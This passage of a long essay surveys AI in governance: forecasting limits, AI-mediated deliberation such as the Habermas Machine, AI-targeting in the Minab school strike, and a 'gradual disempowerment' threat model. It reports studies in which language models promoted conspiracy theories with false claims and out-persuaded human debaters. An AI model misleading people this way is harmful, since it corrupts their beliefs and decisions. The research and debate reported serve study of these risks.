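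ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid these leaks by using questions about future events. That makes the evidence for short-range skill fairly solid, but it doesn't help with measuring long-range skill. A model capable enough to be worth testing has usually been trained on accounts of every major surprise of the past century, so nobody can find out whether it would have predicted them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

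A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. In early 2020, forecasts of Covid-19 infections helped persuade governments to order lockdowns. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that hospitals will run out of beds, the government closes schools and offices in response, and the beds last. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. Someone who had said 5% gets 0.0025, though the government would have done much worse by listening to them. An agency that chose its forecasters by these scores would gradually drop the ones whose warnings it had acted on.

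Some forecasts can cause the events they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. An AI forecast that rival countries will race to build a new weapon could likewise start that race. This risk matters more as forecasts get better, since more people will act on them.

One remedy is to forecast what will happen if nobody acts. Such a forecast is a more useful warning, but nobody can check it once the government acts.

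### Questions nobody asked

A forecaster also needs someone to ask the right question. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a good forecast about hiring software would not have helped it foresee that general-purpose chatbots would soon disrupt its plan.

Good Judgment notes that no benchmark tests whether AI can work out which questions to ask. In the company's own trials, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or didn't make clear what would count as a yes. It also missed the political context that would have made a question useful. The company has an interest in reporting these weaknesses, and models have improved since it published this in April 2026.

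The low price of AI forecasts may help more than their judgement. At $8 per forecast, a government could ask about a thousand possible dangers for $8,000 and repeat the exercise every month. But it would also get false alarms. Suppose ten of the thousand dangers are real, and the system flags nine of them but also 5% of the others. Officials would receive about 59 warnings, of which nine were real. Investigating 59 warnings is much easier than investigating a thousand dangers, but a busy agency might start ignoring the warnings if the first dozen were false.

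### What forecasts could still do

Advocates argue that AI forecasters can earn trust by building a public record. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already publishes predictions from three AI systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Alexander hopes that years of accurate predictions could make people more willing to rely on expert judgement, though he is pessimistic about how much they will notice. Records can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can top a leaderboard by assuming one election result and answering every related question accordingly. And a good record on elections wouldn't show that a system can make good forecasts about new weapons.

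So far, the clearest examples of people acting on AI forecasts come from the companies that make the forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander discusses government use as a future possibility. Neither he nor de Neufville cites a government, or a company outside forecasting and finance, that changed a decision because of an AI forecast.

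De Neufville thinks this is partly because a single probability is hard to use. A minister told there is a 30% chance of a crisis also needs to know why, and what would lower it. Conditional forecasts could help by comparing the chance of a crisis under one policy with the chance under another. AI makes it easy to do this for dozens of policies.

These comparisons can easily mislead. Governments tend to adopt strict rules when danger is already high, so a crisis might be more likely when they adopt them, even if the rules help. Alexander suggests asking the AI directly what difference the policy would make, which works better than a betting market because the AI has no money at stake. FutureSearch added a feature for this after reading a draft of his essay. But the government will adopt only one policy, so nobody will score the forecasts for the others.

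The last argument in favour is that even a few months' warning is valuable when events move fast, if officials can prepare a rule in that time. Bots forecast best over a few months, so they seem well suited to giving such warning.

Whether faster progress would shorten the range of forecasts depends on what makes the future hard to predict. If the difficulty comes from the amount of change rather than the number of days, every forecast's range would shrink. A system that can forecast a year ahead today could forecast only about five weeks ahead if progress were ten times faster. Redoing the forecasts every morning, as a bot can, would help but wouldn't restore the lost range.

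Events that still happen at their usual pace should stay easier to forecast, and many of them involve institutions. In 2025, someone could have asked whether the technical standards for the EU's high-risk AI rules would be ready by August 2, 2026. The question had a clear answer, a fixed date and plenty of public evidence. A trusted forecast that the standards would be late could have given legislators a reason to move the deadline or speed up the standards well before companies had spent money preparing for that date.

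## AI support for public deliberation and negotiation

Even when legislators learn early that a deadline will fail, they still have to agree on what to do about it, which can take much longer than the forecast did. Revising the US rules for allocating donated kidneys took 20 years, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. In the early 2000s, many Americans objected to the existing rules, which were based on how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether these rules were unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula with ten factors, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

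A referendum on the old rules would have taken a day, but it would have shown only how many people disliked them. Deliberation also brings out people's reasons, and those who hear them may change their minds or think of an option that wasn't on the ballot. It takes longer because participants have to learn about the subject, listen to each other, draft a common position and deal with objections to the draft. AI can speed up the drafting, but it is less clear that it can help people learn or listen faster.

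The political scientist James Fishkin argues that deliberation is hard to combine with broad participation and equal influence. Elections include everyone and count votes equally, but voters may hardly think about the issues. Anyone can join an online forum, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to study an issue and recommend a policy, but it leaves out almost everyone else. If AI made good deliberation cheap, many more people could take part.

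A study of an AI tool for deliberation or negotiation might show that people agree faster, that they make better decisions, or only that they like the result more. Researchers mostly measure approval because they can ask participants about it, whereas better decisions are hard to measure because few political questions have a known correct answer.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the mediator works with a group of about five people.

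1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and selects the winner. It repeats the process to produce a few statements for the group.
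5. The participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those too.

The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member who had some training and was promised a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two sets summarised the group's opinions.

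Tessler and colleagues also measured how divided each group was, using the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores zero. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred moving to the larger side. Among the first set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Other groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, didn't move closer together.

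However, the mediation itself may matter more than whether an AI does it. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. If so, the AI's main advantage would be speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person takes several minutes.

That saves only a limited amount of time, because a round with the machine still takes about 15 minutes, nearly all of which participants spend reading, writing and ranking. If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of the two drafts, the round would take 25 minutes, so the machine would make it about 1.7 times as fast. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator but doesn't reduce the work for participants. Faster policy analysis has the same limit. The larger benefit could be scale, because a newer model could read a thousand opinions at once, though Tessler and colleagues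 tested groups of only about five.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population, which met for an hour a week for three weeks. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts and the machine doesn't check facts, so the shift doesn't show that opinions became better informed. A group with mistaken beliefs about prisons could have agreed on a statement that repeated them.

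### What the critics object to

Several critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus rests on a misunderstanding of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that designers make political choices, which participants may never notice, when they decide what the system should aim for, which data to train it on and how to combine rankings.

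Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This is a good defence against the charge that the machine hides conflict, but it makes the approval figures less impressive. Everyone in a group might endorse a statement that some members want higher taxes, others don't, and all want good hospitals, but a finance minister would learn very little from it.

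The machine seems to protect minority views reasonably well. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups, and the first statements gave their views about that much weight. The statements revised after the criticisms gave them 36%. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Participants in the process also never talk to each other directly, which is why *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls it a very controlled form of deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. A group that has to carry out its decision together may need those relationships more than a well-written statement.

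### Helping people talk to each other

Other projects leave the discussion to people and automate its moderation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform developed at Stanford for video discussions among small groups, ideally of eight to 15 people. Software manages the agenda and privately encourages quiet members to speak. In the events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines, each turn lasted up to 45 seconds. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, including at 54 events with at least 100 participants each.

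A Finnish trial randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. This is fairly good evidence that software can replace the moderator in this kind of discussion. Organisers save the time they would have spent on travel and venues, but the discussion itself takes as long as before. Participants also lose the coffee breaks and shared meals where people get to know each other, which Gelauff and colleagues say they haven't been able to reproduce online.

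At large events, small groups write questions for a panel of experts. The platform can now speed up this part of learning by using AI to combine similar questions within minutes of the groups finishing.

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video.

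The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, and about 62% of them scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. But the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style of argument that participants had picked up from it. Human checks on 108 messages reduce this concern.

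Participants changed their opinions by about the same total amount in every condition, but for those who used the chatbot, more of that change came before the meeting. That could help a busy assembly, whose members can reflect at home whenever they have time. Better arguments don't guarantee better conclusions, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether groups reached them.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied "losers' consent", in which people accept a decision as fair even though they wanted a different one. In two days, an AI held more than 90 spoken interviews, each 45 minutes long, about people's experiences of work. In an experiment, 181 people saw decisions they disagreed with. Those who had explored a display of the interviewees' experiences, with clips in their own voices, rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more than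 those who had not.

This matters for a government that has to make unpopular decisions quickly. But the result is only about approval. The display might also make a bad decision easier to accept, and people who feel heard may be slower to demand a correction.

### Correcting beliefs and corrupting them

Conspiracy theories allow a better test of whether AI improves people's judgement, because nearly all of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to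 Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the 20% figure is unchanged.

The AI could respond to the evidence each person found convincing, which a general leaflet can't do. An assembly member who believed a false story about vaccines might learn the facts much faster from such a conversation than from a day of lectures.

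AI can also use the same method to mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in the first three experiments.

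| Version of the AI | When it argued against the theory | When it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | Down 12.1 points | Up 13.6 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | Down 12.9 points | Up 11.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | Down 11.0 points | Up 4.6 points | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading errors as at correcting them, and participants rated its arguments as better when it was misleading them. The instruction removed roughly two-thirds of the harm and hardly weakened the corrections, presumably because true facts mostly count against a false theory. Some harm remained, since a selective choice of true facts can also mislead people. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.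 A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

Research on political persuasion helps explain why conversations with AI can either inform or mislead people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they used many facts and pieces of evidence, while tailoring arguments to the person made little difference. But the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

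The false claims were probably a side effect of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent evidence, it didn't become more persuasive. Listeners respond to the number of claims and seem unable to check them during the conversation, so the truth of what they come to believe depends on whoever instructs the AI.

AI is now more persuasive in text conversations than the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against debaters, including four world champions. AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

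The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore came largely from the speed that makes it attractive for deliberation. A citizens' assembly could remove much of that advantage by slowing its AI down, but it would then save less time.

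People may be safer when they ask the questions themselves. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge about as much as ordinary web searches did. That is encouraging for accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that people learn more from AI than from web search.

### Negotiators that keep secrets

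Negotiation between governments is also slow because each side hides how much it would concede. Suppose one country would accept up to 12 weapons inspections a year and another would be satisfied with eight. Any number from eight to 12 would suit both. But a country that admitted its limit would end up with the worst deal it could tolerate, so the first offers five, the second demands 20, and the talks drag on for months.

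If each country told its real limit to an AI delegate of the kind Forethought proposes, the delegates could settle on the midpoint, ten inspections, within seconds and reveal only that number.

Even the agreement can reveal a country's secret limit. If the first country knows that the delegates chose the midpoint between the two limits, it can use its own limit of 12 and the result of 10 to work out that the other side's limit was 8. The delegates could hide the limits better by choosing at random from the acceptable range.

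Lying is a harder problem. If the first country told its delegate that its limit was nine, the two sides would settle on eight and a half, which it would prefer. But if the second country also exaggerated and asked for at least 11, there would be no deal, even though both would have gained from one. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information of this kind can make it impossible to guarantee every worthwhile trade when taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the deal. AI wouldn't change their result, but it might reduce the amount of private information by checking each side's records confidentially, as Forethought suggests for arms inspections.

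The proposal is still mostly a design. The Habermas Machine offers some indirect evidence, because it also collects each person's views privately and returns only a common statement. Its results show that people can endorse what such a mediator writes. But the participants had no territory or weapons at stake, and little reason to misrepresent their views.

AI delegates would also leave other delays in place. A government's ministers would still have to agree on what they would give up before they could instruct a delegate, and its legislature may have to ratify the negotiated deal.

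### A citizens' assembly on AI

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang proposed leaving the central judgement to people. Their paper, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of the most advanced AI development. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

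They see the race between the United States and China as a stag hunt, a problem named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Everyone would prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose that slowing down together is worth ten to each of two countries, racing is worth six whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the other will too. If it starts at 50%, better information could change its choice without a world government forcing it.

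Landemore and Tang argue that this requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who work by arrangement with a company and judge it against that company's own risk thresholds. An assembly with no stake in the race might be more credible.

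The argument depends on both countries preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If either would rather win, a trusted witness would only confirm that its rival had slowed down, giving it a good opportunity to race ahead. The assembly would also have to persuade governments that don't normally let randomly chosen citizens decide national security questions.

Citizens' assemblies are also slow. France's citizens' convention on climate brought together 150 people for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. At a compression factor of ten, about seven years' worth of technological progress would happen in that time. A global assembly would also need to recruit members from many countries and work in many languages. AI could translate and summarise, but members would still need time to understand the subject and each other. An assembly that met before an intelligence explosion could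 set the conditions for a slowdown in advance, and evaluators could then report when developers had met them.

The assembly's members would also probably use chatbots made by the companies whose pace of AI development they were judging. Given how persuasive these systems are, the assembly would need to choose its AI tools carefully and record their responses.

### Consent in a hurry

A quick decision can still be legitimate. Delay also burdens people, such as the patients who waited under the old kidney rules for 20 years. But consent means little if people didn't understand the choice, couldn't realistically refuse or had no chance to change their minds.

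AI can help people understand a proposal by explaining it in whatever language and detail they need. It can also do unintended harm. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. In a system like the Habermas Machine, those people would then have less influence on which drafts the group saw.

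Delegating the whole discussion to AI would save the most time. *Habermolt* explores this possibility, with AI representatives deliberating on people's behalf. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues instead that participants should exchange the arguments and reach the conclusions themselves. A representative that a person can correct may be good enough for routine questions. But when a decision can't be undone, such as giving digital beings permanent rights, an AI's prediction that people would have agreed is a poor substitute for their thinking about it themselves.

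The chance to change one's mind may be especially important after talking with an AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held straight after such conversations would record many opinions that people wouldn't keep. A government could hold a second vote a few months later, but at a compression factor of ten, five months would bring about four years' worth of new technology. If the first decision could be reversed later, the government could instead let it take effect provisionally and expire unless people confirmed it.

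## AI advice in government, and whether slowness is the main problem

Before a government can confirm or drop a provisional rule, officials have to read the public comments on it. British officials now use AI for part of this reading and have measured how well it does. There is much less evidence about how well AI performs in most of its other government uses.

### What officials use AI for

The British government's AI team built Consult, a tool that sorts the replies to a public consultation into themes, which analysts then check and interpret. The British technology department (DSIT) explains in its publication *Consult* that automating the sorting leaves civil servants more time for the later stages.

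Officials tried the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the official evaluation, found that reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds to check each one. At that rate, one person could check 10,000 responses in about 64 hours. The tool scored 0.76 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when the tool assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one. Correcting its mistakes made almost no difference to which themes were most common.

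That is a large saving, though the tool and the reviewers may have agreed less than it appears. The reviewers were editing the tool's answers, and someone who spends 23 seconds on a response may accept a plausible theme they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Britain's Department for Transport has a similar tool that also relies on people to oversee the results, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*.

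American agencies use AI for many more things than they used to. According to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), they reported 3,611 uses in their latest inventory and labelled 445 of them "high-impact". In an April 2025 memo, the White House had told agencies to adopt AI faster. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) confirms that adoption has sped up, but finds it concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The inventory counts each use once, no matter how much depends on it, so it can't show how many decisions now rest on AI advice.

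Faster reading and drafting might help most in rulemaking. In Caputo's example, the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine-particle pollution. It had to deal with 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. At the Scottish reviewers' pace, fifty people could check that many comments in a little over two weeks. The agency would still have had to settle the science, estimate the costs and prepare for lawsuits.

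### Companies get there first

A company can start using a new model on the day it comes out, but a government office usually can't. *The AI adoption gap* attributes this to too few technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems, strict security requirements, and risk-averse officials. AI also needs well-organised data, and much government data is sensitive or still on paper. The essay predicts that the gap between governments and the private sector will widen, because most of these problems are old and still unfixed.

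Suppose an agency needs 18 months to buy a tool that the companies it regulates can use immediately. If technology were advancing at ten times its usual pace, that delay would leave the agency 15 years of normal progress behind them. AI companies would be even further ahead because they also have their unreleased models.

Regulation is partly a contest between regulators and the firms they regulate. A firm with better AI tools than its regulator can find gaps in a draft rule, raise technical objections faster than officials can answer them, and prepare its lawsuit before the rule is final. The regulator may therefore fall further behind the firm even if it makes decisions faster than it used to.

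Governments could narrow the gap by arranging access to new models in advance and hiring people who know how to use them. But if only presidents and ministers got the strongest tools, it would be harder for courts, legislatures and opposition parties to check the executive, which already has more staff than they do.

### Better decisions or better paperwork

Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could help check the work of expert agencies. He traces the problem to 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways because judges and legislators couldn't keep up with them. Experts can govern a complicated technology, but courts, Congress and the public struggle to tell whether they are doing it well. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted that he sided with the agency when a technical case confused him.

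Judges couldn't check the science, so they checked whether the agency had kept a record, given reasons and answered objections. Agencies learned to write enormous records that would survive a lawsuit, which made government slower and even harder to follow. Caputo thinks the Supreme Court's recent decisions try to fix this by moving power from agencies to courts, Congress and the president, whose responsibility is easier to see. He agrees about the problem, but thinks this solution makes government less capable just as it needs more expertise.

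He proposes making agencies easier to understand without simplifying them. An AI system could translate a technical record into plain language, pick out the assumptions the conclusion depends on, and let a judge or a citizen ask about them. How much it could help depends on the kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Example | What AI could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases under fixed criteria | Disability benefits | Faster answers, personal explanations, measurable error rates | A fair chance to contest a refusal |
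| Technical rules | Air quality limits | Summaries of evidence, tests of key assumptions | An answer where the science is uncertain |
| Conflicts between values | Privacy against security | A clear account of the options and who gains or loses | The democratic authority to choose |

Caputo wants three changes in the law to go with this. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests and versions. If an update changed a system enough that it was in effect applying a different rule, the agency would have to go through a new procedure. Judges, who used to defer to agencies' expertise, would instead defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI.

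For benefit claims, the audit is fairly straightforward. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year with AI, and independent examiners decide 1,000 of them again, chosen at random. If they disagree with 40, the error rate is about 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points, so roughly 4,000 people a year get the wrong answer. Courts could not learn the error rate from individual appeals. The rule about updates looks more burdensome, because leading models now change every few months, and an agency that had to repeat a long procedure each time would probably keep using an old model.

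James Broughel, an economist who has spent his career studying regulation, thinks Caputo has left out what officials want. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he argues that the process the public sees is largely a formality and that agencies mostly make their decisions elsewhere. If so, an agency with AI would reach the same decision as before and justify it better. It could answer every objection in the file within a week, which would satisfy a court that checked only whether it had answered them.

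Broughel also expects AI to make the information that agencies receive less reliable. A detailed comment on a draft rule used to be expensive to write, so sending one showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. If AI cuts the cost of such a comment from, say, $20,000 to $20, anyone can send a thousand, and officials can no longer tell which came from people with real knowledge. Officials may start discounting all comments, which would give knowledgeable people less reason to write. Fake comments were already a problem in 2017, when nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of net neutrality were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general.

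Broughel's own evidence suggests, however, that public comments have some effect on rules. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Agencies could also ask commenters to prove who they are, which would screen out fake commenters but not well-written, baseless comments from real companies.

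In a note published with the essay, Caputo accepts that agencies might put on "scrutability theater" and that legal reform is probably necessary. He replies that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to examine decisions directly. A judge's AI might rerun an agency's cost estimate with different assumptions and find that the conclusion depends on one implausible number. Such testing would catch bad arguments, but not good arguments for decisions that officials had made for other reasons. Even so, a decision that can survive the testing is better than one that can't.

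They disagree less than it first appears, because both want agencies to be answerable for more than their paperwork. Broughel would hold agencies accountable for outcomes, which seems right where results arrive quickly, as with benefit claims. It is much harder where a policy takes ten years to work, because an agency could spend those years explaining why it hadn't worked yet.

### Trade-offs that nobody can optimise

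Some people expect AI to do far more than help officials explain themselves. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider how artificial general intelligence might automate decisions within agencies and change the agencies' structure. They describe the possibility of a single vast system that could complete any task an agency needed, at inhuman speed and without emotion. They also warn that it could push a society towards despotism.

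The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think this misunderstands what bureaucracies do. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they object to seeing an agency as a machine for carrying out its leader's orders and officials as its faulty parts. Much of an agency's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. In the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to divide materials between the military and civilians. There was no formula for how many refrigerators a tank was worth, and a faster computer wouldn't have found one.

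Stronger AI wouldn't solve the problem of how to divide steel between two groups of people. AI can propose a division, perhaps a better one than an official would, but there is no test for it to train against. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a division is only more or less acceptable to the people it affects.

Farrell and Shalizi add that agencies coordinate sideways and upwards as well as down. An official in a field office who bends a rule to fit local conditions may be disobeying, or may be the first person to notice that the rule is wrong. AI that made everyone follow head office exactly would prevent the disobedience, but also the discovery of bad rules. They cite China under Mao, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central government took grain as surplus when there was none, and more than 30 million people starved. Reports written by AI wouldn't necessarily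 prevent this, because officials whose careers depended on the reports could give the AI flattering documents.

Their worry about unusual information applies to tools like Consult. Statistical models are trained to do well on average, so they can do badly on rare cases. Yet a consultation is most valuable when somebody mentions a problem that nobody in government had thought of. If one response in a thousand does this, a tool could miss all of them with little change to its F1 score or to the ranking of themes, which the Scottish evaluation treats as the main basis for policy recommendations.

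This part of the case may hold up less well over time. Officials can now have a strong model read each response separately and look for anything unexpected, which no human team could do with 700,000 comments. Hiding a few novel responses among ordinary ones would be an easy way to test whether the model finds the right ones. Farrell and Shalizi themselves think language models are very good at translating between the jargons of different departments and at joining up information scattered across a large organisation.

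### The strike on Minab

The most serious test of fast, AI-supported decisions in government came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds.

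One of them was a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

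Press reports agree that American intelligence on the site was years out of date. Officials believed it was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted that the building was a school, but the people choosing targets missed the note. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's unpublished review reportedly also blames staff cuts and reliance on Palantir's system (International Business Times UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that, the year before the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth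 drastically scaled back an office Congress had created to prevent such strikes.

AI's share of the blame is disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Semafor's sources blame people, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September article in Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

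These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A person may well have made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus also believes. But Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it. Human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewer has a few minutes and the same wrong file as the software. Disasters like this can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error under pressure.

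Correcting the mistake took much longer than making it. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit. Within a week, reviewers were beginning to see that old intelligence was partly to blame. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon held them back for further examination because the failures went back years. By then the campaign had struck at least 13,000 targets. By September, the command in charge had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*). In late November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings.

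The military changed its practice, but outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the right problem, because they don't know what Maven recommended, who saw the warnings or how long anyone spent on the target.

The case shows why deciding faster and correcting faster are separate goals. Suppose a targeting staff approves 40 strikes a day, one in 1,000 has the same hidden flaw, and the staff takes 50 days to find and fix the cause. It will approve about two flawed strikes in that time. If software raises the number of strikes to 400 a day and nothing else changes, it will approve about 20. To keep the total at two, the staff would have to find and fix the cause in five days or make the flaw one-tenth as common. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for tools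 that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November 3 midterm elections. Elections are a slow and imprecise way to correct mistakes, and this one wasn't about a targeting database. But it gave people outside the government some power over those who ran the war.

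### If people lost the power to object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if there is no sudden leap in AI and no AI plots against them. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but they don't do so automatically.
2. People keep them in line in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they are also needed, because these systems run on human work and thought.
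3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose much of their influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law, and the new law can make it wealthier.
6. If several systems drift away from what people want at once, people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

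The argument depends mostly on its second step. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. A strike hurts an employer because the strikers are hard to replace. If AI could replace them all by the next morning, the strike would do the employer little harm. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages likewise has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and that reason would be weaker if it relied on taxes from AI companies instead.

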